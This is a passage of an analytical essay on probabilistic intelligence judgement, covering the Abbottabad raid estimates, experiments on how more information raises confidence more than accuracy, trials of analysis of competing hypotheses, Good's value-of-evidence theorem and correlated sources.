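Many people resist this conclusion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that most people would rather bet on an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. To justify both choices, they would have to believe that red and black each make up less than half of the unknown urn.

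The estimates need not have equal weight. The analysts might have misread the courier's remark to his friend. Suppose the chance that bin Laden was in the compound is 80 per cent if they read it correctly and 40 per cent if they did not, and that they are twice as likely to have read it correctly as to have misread it. The overall chance is then the weighted average, (2 × 80 + 40) / 3, or about 67 per cent.

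Friedman and Zeckhauser treat a disagreement between several people the same way, by averaging their estimates. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69 per cent, well above the president's 50. They suggest that he leaned towards caution, or called it fifty-fifty as people often do with complicated questions. They think caution should affect the decision, not the estimate. A cautious official would give a lower estimate of the chance that bin Laden was in the house, but a higher estimate of the chance of a coming terrorist attack. Both estimates would then mix how likely something is with how bad it would be to get it wrong.

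The figure of 69 is rough, because it counts the large group near 80 as a single estimate. Counting each person separately would raise it, but those people had been looking at the same evidence and discussing it with each other, so their estimates were hardly independent. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the red team, and they allow that John may have been too close to the lead to judge it well. The average is 78 without the red team's 40, 60 without John's 95, and 70 without either. All of these averages support "probably" rather than even odds.

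### How far the estimate might move

Obama could also learn little from the spread of numbers about whether to wait. That decision depends on how far the estimate might still move, which Friedman and Zeckhauser call its "responsiveness". They imagine three reports he might have received in April 2011, each starting from an estimate of 70 per cent.

| Prospect for the next month | Where the estimate might end up |
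|---|---|
| No new information | 60, 70 or 80 per cent, each equally likely |
| Some new information | 80 per cent (a 75 per cent chance), 50 per cent (a 20 per cent chance), or certainty that he is not there (a 5 per cent chance) |
| Possible proof | Still 70 per cent (a 50 per cent chance), certainty that he is there (a 35 per cent chance), or certainty that he is not (a 15 per cent chance) |

In each case the possible results must average 70 per cent, because an analyst who expects on balance to be surer next month already has a reason to be surer today. The reports might still lead to different decisions. Waiting gains almost nothing in the first case, but has an even chance of settling the question in the last.

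Abbottabad was probably closest to the first case. According to Kompas, John had told Panetta by about February that the information was unlikely to get much better and that the opportunity would not last forever. Panetta passed this on to the president. In the Miller Center's *Leon Panetta Oral History*, Panetta recalled that Vice President Biden disagreed and thought they probably needed more intelligence. Two people who both put the odds at 60 per cent could still disagree about whether to wait.

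On the radio, Friedman suggested that the advisers could have told Obama that the chance was 65 per cent, that individual estimates ranged from 40 to 95 per cent, and that after about 40 reviews they probably weren't going to do better. His interviewer said that a president would next want to know who had given the low estimate. Friedman agreed that the president should ask.

### Whether the numbers hid the uncertainty

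The economists John Kay and Mervyn King reject this approach in *The Point Of Probabilities*. They think Obama's "50-50" meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, whereas Friedman and Zeckhauser assumed it meant a probability of 0.5. Kay and King quote Obama's later complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" rather than more useful information.

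They may well be right about what he meant. People say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "who knows", and his 55-45 a week after the raid could have been just as loose. If so, comparing his 50 with the average of 69 does not show that he gave the low estimates too much weight.

The objection is weaker as an argument against using numbers at all. Obama presumably would not have sent troops into Pakistan for a 2 per cent chance of finding bin Laden, so he needed at least a rough idea of the odds to decide whether they were good enough. Calling the situation uncertain would not have given him that, because the word could describe a 10 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance.

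But Obama could not tell from the figures alone why one adviser said 95 per cent and another 40 on the same evidence. They might have disagreed about whether the courier still worked for al-Qaeda, how closely the hidden family matched bin Laden's, or only how often promising leads turn out to be wrong. Each disagreement would have suggested a different next question. An average leaves out the reasons for the disagreement, so Friedman and Zeckhauser's single figure would have helped Obama only if those reasons came with it.

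Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who teaches analysis at the agency, told NPR that "67 percent" sounds as if the analysts really know what will happen, and that the CIA told its analysts to use phrases such as "highly likely" instead. The figures in the Abbottabad debate surprised him. Kay and King, by contrast, write that after the failures over Iraq the government expected analysts to put their confidence into numbers. Practice evidently varied. The CIA had expressed its late 2010 judgement in words, and the percentages seem to have come mostly from people answering questions in meetings.

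Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that verbal estimates have the same problem, but it is harder to see. "Remote" might mean one chance in ten or one in a million, and an official who has to act on the estimate will choose his own number. False precision is a drawback of numbers, but an analyst can reduce it by saying "about two in three".

### Good judgement or luck

The raid may seem to show that John was right and the sceptics were wrong. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Because bin Laden was there, John's 95 per cent scores (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025, Morell's 60 per cent scores 0.16, and an estimate of 40 per cent scores 0.36.

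The analyst who told the troops she was 100 per cent sure gets a perfect score of 0. A single outcome always gives the best score to whoever was most extreme in the right direction, whether or not the evidence justified it. The last column of the table shows how each forecaster would have scored on ten leads as good as Abbottabad, giving the same number every time, if bin Laden had been there in six of them.

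| Estimate | Score, since he was there | Score if he had been absent | Average over ten cases, six of them true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
| 80 per cent | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 60 per cent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 per cent | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Over the ten cases, the 60 per cent estimate scores best and the 95 per cent estimate scores worst, even though 95 scores much better on Abbottabad alone. If nine of the ten leads had been good, 95 would have beaten 60, with a score of 0.09 against 0.18, where lower is better. The ranking therefore depends on how often leads of this quality turn out to be right, which nobody can learn from a single case.

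The outcome is still some evidence about who judged better. If you draw a red marble from one of the two urns described earlier, the chance that you picked the urn with 80 per cent red marbles rises from 50 to 67 per cent. By the same reasoning, finding bin Laden should make people trust those who estimated 80 per cent somewhat more than those who estimated 40.

A better test would be a long record of such estimates. McRaven's command chased many leads on bin Laden, and if analysts had attached a probability to each, somebody could have checked how often the leads rated at 80 per cent proved correct. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that the agencies' methods for judging analysts' performance are underdeveloped, partly because analysts rarely state their estimates in a form that can be scored. Making such checks possible is probably the strongest argument for using numbers rather than Pollack's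 phrases, which do not offer the same benefit.

Without such a record, the only test of the estimates is the reasoning behind them. The analysts looked for other explanations, let outsiders examine the case, and told the president that they had no direct evidence. "Probably there" was a sound conclusion from what they had. The 95 per cent estimate is harder to defend because it left one chance in 20 for all the alternatives together, including another al-Qaeda leader, a courier with a new employer, and bin Laden's family living there without him. Brennan seems to have understood the odds. Shortly before the raid, he told a meeting that bin Laden's absence would not be an intelligence failure.

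### The estimate and the decision to raid

How likely bin Laden was to be there is a separate question from whether to send troops. If an official thinks the benefit of getting him is three times as great as the harm of raiding the wrong house, a raid is worthwhile at any probability above 25 per cent, so even the lowest estimate, 30 per cent, would justify it. If the official thinks the harm is twice as great as the benefit, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, and Morell's estimate of 60 per cent is too low.

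Some of the argument in the White House was about these consequences. Gates doubted the intelligence, but he had also been in the Situation Room in 1980 when an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran ended in disaster. A raid on the compound could end in disaster too, even if bin Laden was there. Perry writes that Gates later came to support the raid because his undersecretaries made a compelling case for it. Gates does not seem to have learned anything new about who lived in the compound. Panetta used a test from his days in Congress and asked what an average citizen would do with the best information on bin Laden since Tora Bora. He thought the citizen would go ahead with the raid, which does not require a probability above one half that bin Laden was there.

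Choosing a raid also reduced the harm that a wrong assessment could do. A bomb big enough to destroy the compound would have flattened nearby homes, and a drone strike on the man in the courtyard might have left nobody sure whom it had killed. A raid could provide certainty, according to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum. Obama also made the operation covert, so that the United States could deny the raid if bin Laden was absent and the troops got out unnoticed. Panetta's final order included the instruction "if he isn't in there, get the hell out!" McRaven said the probability made little difference to his plan, because his troops would do the same things at the compound whether it was 50 or 90 per cent.

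## Experiments on how more information affects accuracy and confidence

Officials reviewed the Abbottabad intelligence about 40 times before the raid, and the agencies had thousands of pages of reporting on Iraq. Neither case can show whether the extra reading improved anyone's judgement, because each provides only one outcome to check. Psychologists can test this by asking people many questions, giving them more information in stages, and checking their answers at each stage.

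### The horse-race study

The best-known experiment of this kind is about horse racing. Slovic (1973) described it while it was still under way, in a talk to investment researchers titled *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, later introduced it to intelligence analysts. His 1979 article on the subject became the chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* in his book on analysis (CIA, 1999).

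Paul Slovic's team recruited eight experienced handicappers, people who predict races from the horses' records. The team showed them 88 items from a typical record, such as the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's past results and the number of days since the last race. Each handicapper chose the five items he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. The researchers gave him data from 40 past races, with nothing that identified the horses, and asked him to name the first five finishers in order. He predicted every race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 of his chosen items per horse, and stated his confidence each time.

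*Additional information*, an online chapter on decision-making, gives the percentages. With five items, the handicappers picked 17 per cent of the winners and expected to pick 19 per cent, so they judged their own ability well. They also did better than chance, since each race had ten horses. They still picked 17 per cent with ten items and with 40, but they expected to pick 24 per cent with ten and more than 30 per cent with 40.

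That mistake could be expensive. A handicapper who gives a horse a 30 per cent chance of winning will back it at 3 to 1, expecting to make 20 cents on each dollar. If its real chance is 17 per cent, he will lose an average of 32 cents on each dollar. With only five items of information, he would have estimated the chance at 19 per cent and refused the bet.

*Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) quotes Slovic's warning that the flat average was "somewhat misleading". With more information, all eight handicappers became more confident, but three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. These differences in accuracy may be mostly luck, since 17 per cent of 40 races is only about seven winners, and a handicapper's total could easily vary by two or three.

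The study also could not rule out a small average improvement. Eight people each predicted 40 races, making 320 predictions at each level of information, so the margin of error around the 17 per cent is about four percentage points. The margin would be wider if the eight tended to pick the same horses. The study would probably have detected an improvement as large as the rise in confidence, which was more than 11 points.

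The handicappers also judged races a second time. When they had more items, they were more confident, but their second rankings differed more from their first.

### Psychologists and football experts

Stuart Oskamp found much the same thing in 1965 with 32 psychologists of varying experience. According to Heuer, Oskamp divided the case file of a fairly normal person into four parts covering successive periods of his life. After reading each part, the psychologists answered 25 questions about his personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. Their confidence rose strongly as they read on, but their accuracy hardly improved.

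One objection to Slovic's experiment is that the handicappers received their most useful items first and had little left to learn. Oskamp's experiment partly answers this objection because the psychologists read the file in chronological order. However, they all read about the same person. If the later parts of that file contained little that bore on the 25 questions, nobody could have done much better by reading them.

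Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). Experts on American college football predicted who would win games and by how many points, without knowing which teams were playing. They began with six statistics for each team, such as average yards gained per game, and received six more in each of four further rounds.

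With six statistics, the experts picked the winner 63 per cent of the time and were 68 per cent confident on average. With all 30, they were right 67 per cent of the time and 79 per cent confident. The extra information improved their accuracy slightly, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 5 percentage points to 12.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the experts overvalued the 24 extra statistics. Their accuracy rose from 63 per cent (odds of 1.7 to 1) to 67 per cent (about 2 to 1), so the extra statistics, as the experts used them, had a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.2. But their confidence rose from odds of about 2.1 to 1 to odds of about 3.8 to 1, as though the ratio had been 1.8.

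Tsai and her colleagues think people fail to allow for the limits on how much information they can use. Someone who can weigh only a handful of statistics at once will not benefit fully from 30, but will feel as confident as if they had. Heuer cites research that fits this explanation. Stock market analysts predicted the long-term price rises of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given each factor. A statistical model based on their predictions described their decisions better than their own explanations did. They had relied on a few factors and overestimated the influence of the rest. At least eight studies in various fields had tested people's insight into their own judgements this way.

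Markman suggests confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing conclusion, as another reason. Not every statistic favours the same team, so a longer list gives an expert more freedom to choose the ones that fit his prediction. Using fewer items or letting a formula combine them would help if the trouble is limited capacity, but if it is confirmation bias, people need something that makes them take other explanations seriously.

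More information can even make predictions worse. In an experiment in Hall and colleagues' *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), people predicting professional basketball games from performance statistics became less accurate when the researchers also told them the teams' names. In a betting experiment in the same paper, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped them. The names presumably reminded people of reputations and loyalties that were poorer guides than the statistics.

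Knowing a subject well may also help less than it seems to. In *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011) asked Turkish and English students to forecast English football matches. The Turkish students knew very little about English football and picked the teams or cities they had heard of, yet they did about as well as the English students.

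### What Heuer concluded

Heuer argued that once experienced analysts have the minimum information they need for an informed judgement, more information usually makes them more confident but not more accurate. He thought some further information was useful, because accuracy depends on having the right facts about the few things that matter most, and on understanding which things those are and how they affect each other. But most of what reaches an analyst is more detail about familiar matters, or facts that barely affect the conclusion. This material raises confidence because so much of it seems to support the conclusion.

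The Iraq reporting contained plenty of examples. After Curveball's first few dozen reports, another description of a mobile plant added more detail of a familiar kind. But learning that rockets of the Nasser 81's type typically use the same alloy as the aluminium tubes could by itself have changed an analyst's mind about the tubes.

Heuer also distinguished between kinds of question. Analysts have well-established procedures for judging whether an army division is ready for combat, so more complete data on its equipment and training should improve their answer. They have no such procedure for judging what a foreign leader intends, and their answer depends heavily on the assumptions they bring to the data.

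Heuer thought intelligence analysts usually form a picture first and then choose the pieces that fit. This differs from the common comparison of their work to assembling a mosaic, in which every extra piece makes the picture clearer. He preferred to compare analysts to doctors, who think of several possible illnesses and order tests to tell them apart. In research on medical diagnosis, students who said they concentrated on collecting information thoroughly were significantly less accurate than average. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because less able students may be more inclined to collect everything.

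He himself cautioned that, despite the experiments, more information does sometimes improve accuracy, and that information contradicting an analyst's view can make the analyst less confident.

### When irrelevant details weaken a judgement

In one group of experiments, irrelevant information made people's judgements less extreme. The psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described this "dilution effect" in 1981. Suppose you learn that a man has been late for work every day this month, and conclude that he will probably be late tomorrow. Then learning that he has brown hair and two sisters should not change your estimate, but in experiments of this kind, people tend to lower it.

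One possible reason is that people average pieces of evidence when they should multiply them. A useful fact with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 80 per cent. An irrelevant fact has a ratio of 1, so adding it should leave the probability at 80 per cent. But the geometric average of 4 and 1, the square root of their product, is 2, which gives only 67 per cent. Averaging would also make weak supporting evidence lower the estimate. A second fact with a ratio of 1.5 should raise the probability from 80 to 86 per cent, but averaging would reduce it to 71 per cent.

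The dilution effect seems to contradict the horse-race study, where extra items made people surer. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, suggest an explanation that may reconcile the two: irrelevant details change how well a person seems to fit a category. Brown hair and two sisters make the latecomer sound like an ordinary man instead of a typical latecomer. If the irrelevant details are typical of the category, such as an untidy desk, the effect can disappear, or reverse so that people become more certain.

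If that is right, the number of details matters less than whether they fit the story. Curveball's technical descriptions sounded like what an engineer from a secret weapons plant would know, so they would have strengthened belief in him even where a fabricator could have supplied them just as easily. This is consistent with the analysts' own explanation that they trusted him partly because of the technical detail, although experiments on tribes, patients or latecomers cannot prove that it happened at the CIA.

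Other psychologists doubt that people are simply combining the evidence badly. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* tested the effect with simple visual stimuli, asking people to judge likelihood ratios directly, and interprets the results as inference. People may reasonably infer something from an irrelevant fact, for example that it matters because the experimenter mentioned it.

### How far the experiments apply to intelligence

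Slovic's study is more famous than a sample of eight handicappers justifies. The university that holds his talk lists it as a presentation, and Heuer cites an unpublished manuscript. The football studies matter more for the general claim because they found the same pattern with different people and a different task.

Slovic's handicappers and the football experts in the study Markman describes also judged the same events several times. A person may feel surer of his pick partly because he has already made it three times. To separate the effects of repetition and information, researchers would have to give different amounts of information to different groups and ask each group only once.

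The biggest difference between these experiments and intelligence work is that the experiments used only true data. Participants given horses' records or football teams' yards per game only had to decide how much each fact mattered, while the analysts working on Iraq also had to decide which reports to believe. More reports from a dishonest source can lower accuracy, but more information can also expose a liar, as the travel records did with Curveball. A study that uses only true data cannot measure either effect.

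Another difference is that the handicappers received more columns from the same chart, all describing the past, while analysts following a crisis learn of new events. In a large forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, forecasters became more accurate as information came in, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. They were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and training combined with teamwork reduced this to 1.

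### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Intelligence agencies seldom track the accuracy of their forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines the record of one exception, a Canadian unit. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) identifies the unit as the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which informs government leaders about the Middle East and Africa, and notes that Alan Barnes used to work there.

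Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts from reports that the unit had written between March 2005 and December 2011. Each had a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts then checked what had happened.

The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their average squared-difference score, calculated as in the section on the Abbottabad estimates, was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Someone who gave the overall frequency of such events as every forecast would have scored 0.24.

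The analysts were also underconfident, by an average of nearly 8 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes found that the forecasts would have matched events much better if a reader had treated 75 per cent as 90 and 25 per cent as 10. The underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes interpret this as professional caution. The analysts gave few probabilities between 40 and 60 per cent, so they were not simply hedging.

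These results are open to some doubt because the researchers had to leave out some forecasts. About 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts had outcomes too vague to judge, and another 16 per cent of all forecasts used words such as "might" with no number. When Mandel and Barnes gave the vague outcomes partial scores, the average score worsened only to 0.090. Treating each forecast without a number as a probability of 50 per cent gave an average of 0.097, which is still good.

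The follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that the results were good because the questions were easy. An easy question might be whether a country will start a war in the next six months, since most do not. The study covered 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used verbal probabilities, such as "likely", that the researchers could turn into numbers. These were also accurate and underconfident, and the reports' key judgements were as good as the rest.

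The Canadian record shows that analysts with access to a great deal of information need not become overconfident. But nobody gave some analysts more information than others, so the record does not show what effect the amount has. The forecasts also concerned events whose outcomes later became known, so analysts could learn from their mistakes. An analyst who wrongly believed in 1999 that Iraq had a hidden stockpile would have received no such correction before the invasion.

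*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) finds that national security officials tend to be overconfident, which makes it harder to generalise from the Canadian results. Both results may be right, because the Canadian figures come from published assessments by a specialist unit that routinely attached numbers to its forecasts. An official giving a personal opinion may lack both that practice and an editor.

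### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known remedy for confirmation bias is a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. British and American government handbooks for analysts recommend it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, describe the steps:

1. List all the possible explanations, which must exclude one another, and all the relevant evidence.
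2. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence.
3. Mark whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.
4. Remove or move down the items that do little to separate the explanations.
5. Count the inconsistent evidence against each explanation and choose the one with the least, ignoring the evidence in its favour.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong.
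7. List future events that would support or undermine it.

The aluminium tubes show what this could achieve.

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq could make rotors from the tubes | Consistent | Consistent |
| The tubes match the Nasser 81 rocket exactly | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Army analysts think the walls are too thick for a rocket | Consistent | Inconsistent |

An analyst following the procedure would improve the analysis by discarding the first row, which held evidence that had persuaded many people at the CIA and DIA. But the remaining rows would leave one mark against each explanation, because the analyst cannot tell from the table that the army's analysts were wrong about rockets.

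Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) also departs from Bayes' rule. It gives no instructions for using a prior, and counting inconsistencies loses most of the information about how strong each piece of evidence is. Critics add that working through the evidence row by row discourages analysts from asking whether several items have a common source. Curveball's reports, for example, could have filled a hundred rows even though they all came from one person.

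### Trials of the method

Dhami and colleagues tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, who had on average 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, were trained in ACH for half a day and told to use it. The others could work as they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5 per cent of the region's population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The analysts received 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that each fact applied to. A truth serum guaranteed that he had not lied. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was a Conda, 31 per cent that he was a Dengo, 15 per cent a Bango and 8 per cent an Acanda.

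The sizes of the tribes strongly affected these results. Dividing each result by the tribe's share of the population leaves only the effect of the 12 facts. On those facts alone, Conda and Acanda are about equally likely, at roughly a third each, so an analyst who ignored population could easily choose a tribe with only an 8 per cent chance of being right.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
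|---|---|---|
| Took account of how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some totals are smaller because not every analyst wrote down enough to judge. ACH made analysts pay more attention to diagnostic evidence and to their assumptions, but it seems to have drawn their attention away from the population figures. Analysts who used it were no more likely to find the right answer, and neither group did much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

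Most of the trained analysts also did not follow the method fully. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires, and 19 combined evidence for and against. Combining both is the better choice under Bayes' rule, so some of them may have done better than if they had followed ACH fully.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examines the probabilities that the same analysts gave. Those who used ACH were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they should not count as two independent failures of the method.

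In a separate trial, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches. She based her scenario mainly on the WMD Commission's account of Iraq, so it was closer to real intelligence work than the tribes scenario. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give too much weight to information because of when it arrives. The possibility of deception or dishonesty had the most influence on whether participants judged information credible.

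Whitesmith's trial of ACH was small, so its failure to find a benefit is only weak evidence that there is none. She calculated that the trial had a 78 per cent chance of detecting a large effect but only a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium one. It would therefore miss a medium benefit 55 per cent of the time, and would correctly find nothing 95 per cent of the time if there were no benefit. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.58 for a medium benefit against none. Someone who had put the probability of a medium benefit at 50 per cent should lower it to 37 per cent.

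Earlier trials were even smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe one led by Paul Lehner, with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no experience of analysis. The experienced participants had been less biased to begin with. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, by Maegherman and colleagues, reports a 2021 trial on criminal evidence in which people favoured evidence of innocence whether or not they used ACH. The researchers therefore found no bias towards guilt that ACH could have corrected, and the participants did not apply the method properly.

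A defender of ACH could say that these trials leave out its most valuable step, which is thinking of possible explanations. The instructions in the tribe experiment named all four tribes, so the analysts did not have to think of any explanations themselves. The US agencies never examined the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, and a procedure that made them list it as a hypothesis might have helped even if they then weighed the evidence badly. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That argument is persuasive about weighing evidence, but much less so about thinking of explanations, which their task did not require.

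Dhami and colleagues suggest several alternatives with better evidence behind them. One is to ask people to imagine how they would have reacted if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way, which makes them less likely to dismiss evidence they dislike. Another is a video game that shows players their own confirmation bias and lets them practise avoiding it. A single session reduced the bias for at least two months. They also mention Bayes' rule, which would have given the right tribe, though they expect analysts to need help with the calculations.

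## When more data improves an assessment: the two cases compared

The handicappers and football experts used extra information badly, but the information may still have been useful. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone who reasons perfectly, evidence that takes no time or money to collect never lowers the expected success of a decision. This result is the strongest argument for collecting more data.

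Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed about a racehorse. One person knows only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another knows that and much else. Ayer asked why it is better to bet using the second person's probability of a win, when each person can correctly work out a probability from what he knows. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs Good's answer and shows that several people had found versions of it earlier, including the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

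### Good's theorem

A hypothetical official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that bin Laden is in a certain house. He counts a successful raid as a gain of 1 and a raid on the wrong house as a loss of 2. A raid is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, so he does nothing, which is worth 0. Somebody then offers him a free photograph of the occupant. It has an 80 per cent chance of resembling bin Laden if bin Laden is there, and a 20 per cent chance if he is not.

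The official should look at it. A resemblance would raise the probability to 86 per cent and make a raid worth 0.57. Without a resemblance, the probability would fall to 27 per cent and he would still do nothing. The chance of a resemblance is 56 per cent, so looking first is worth 0.56 × 0.57, or 0.32, compared with 0 if he doesn't look.

Good's proof covers every decision of this kind. Let f(j, k) be the amount that choice j adds to the expected result in cases where report k arrives. Then

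Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of reading the report and then choosing. The right side is the value of making a single choice in advance. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxation. A government that can set different taxes in each state can do at least as well as one that must set the same taxes everywhere, because it can make them all the same. If one choice is best whatever the report contains, the two sides are equal, and reading the report neither helps nor hurts.

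The theorem is about averages, so a particular photograph may still mislead. It also applies to evidence people already have, because Good treated consulting one's own records as another observation, worth making whenever it takes negligible effort. By that reasoning, the army's rocket analysts should have looked up the dimensions of the Nasser 81.

### Where its assumptions failed in Iraq

Good's result assumes that evidence takes no time or money to gather and use. Analysts had less than three weeks to draft the NIE. Reading another description of a mobile plant left them less time to find out where the earlier descriptions had come from.

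The reader must also know how reliable each report is. Suppose the photograph is so blurred that it has a 50 per cent chance of resembling bin Laden whoever is in it, but the official thinks it is as reliable as the one described above. Half the time he will see a resemblance, believe there is an 86 per cent chance that bin Laden is there, and order a raid. The chance is still 60 per cent, so each raid has an expected value of −0.2, and having the free photograph leaves him worse off by 0.1 on average. Analysts overvalued reports in the same way when they treated Curveball's repeated accounts as fresh confirmation.

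Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos on other ways the theorem can fail. People may forget things, think wishfully, cling to their beliefs, fail to imagine a possibility or take a signal at face value. Several of these happened in the Iraq case. Analysts forgot that one report on mobile plants came from a known fabricator. No agency published an analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. Collectors often had instructions to look for material that supported the analysts' view, so finding it meant less than it seemed to.

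For more data to help, collecting it must also not change what is being observed. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra information can do harm in strategic situations, where one side's actions change what the other is likely to do. Iraq knew how American satellites worked and took steps to avoid them. In Abbottabad, the CIA declined to send in a spy partly because the residents might have noticed and fled.

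More evidence may mislead even a careful Bayesian. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, he can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so he will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and he will lose. Wherever the hand points, the glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look more likely, so he would do better not to look. The example only works if he cannot tell exactly what he has learned from the glance, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

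*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem also does not apply to people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as a single probability. Someone who had read only that the agencies had "high confidence" might well have had beliefs that imprecise.

### How a hundred reports can be worth two

Reports whose errors have a common cause are worth less than their number suggests, and a formula gives the size of the loss. Take n estimates of the same quantity, such as the size of a stockpile. Let v be the variance of each estimate, a measure of how widely its errors spread, and let p be the correlation between the errors of any two. If p is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if p is 1 they are identical. The average of the estimates then has a variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)p) / n. The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective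 number of estimates:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)p)

A hundred reports with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 100 / 50.5, or about 2.

| Correlation between errors | 10 reports | 100 reports | 1,000 reports | Limit (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second hundred reports would raise the effective number from 1.98 to 1.99. A single report from a source with independent errors would raise it to 2.98, if the analyst weighted it correctly. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that the limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

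People rarely know p for intelligence reports, but researchers can measure it when they have the right answers. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) asked nine AI models from seven model families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. On a similar set of questions, the best single model scored 84 per cent and the majority vote only 78.

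The agencies' agreement about Iraq may have had the same weakness, though nobody has measured how correlated their errors were. On the aluminium tubes, the majority outvoted the department that knew most about centrifuges.

The formula was made for numerical estimates with random errors, so for a single informant who may be lying, the limit set by his honesty is the better guide. The formula also concerns correlated errors, which are easy to confuse with agreement. Honest witnesses who saw the same event will agree because they are all correct, so an analyst has to find out how the reports came about to estimate p.

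### When a large sample is biased

Large numbers can also mislead if some answers are more likely to be recorded than others. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much this matters when someone uses a sample to estimate an average for a whole population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the identity

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The important term is ρ, the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer is in the data. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero.

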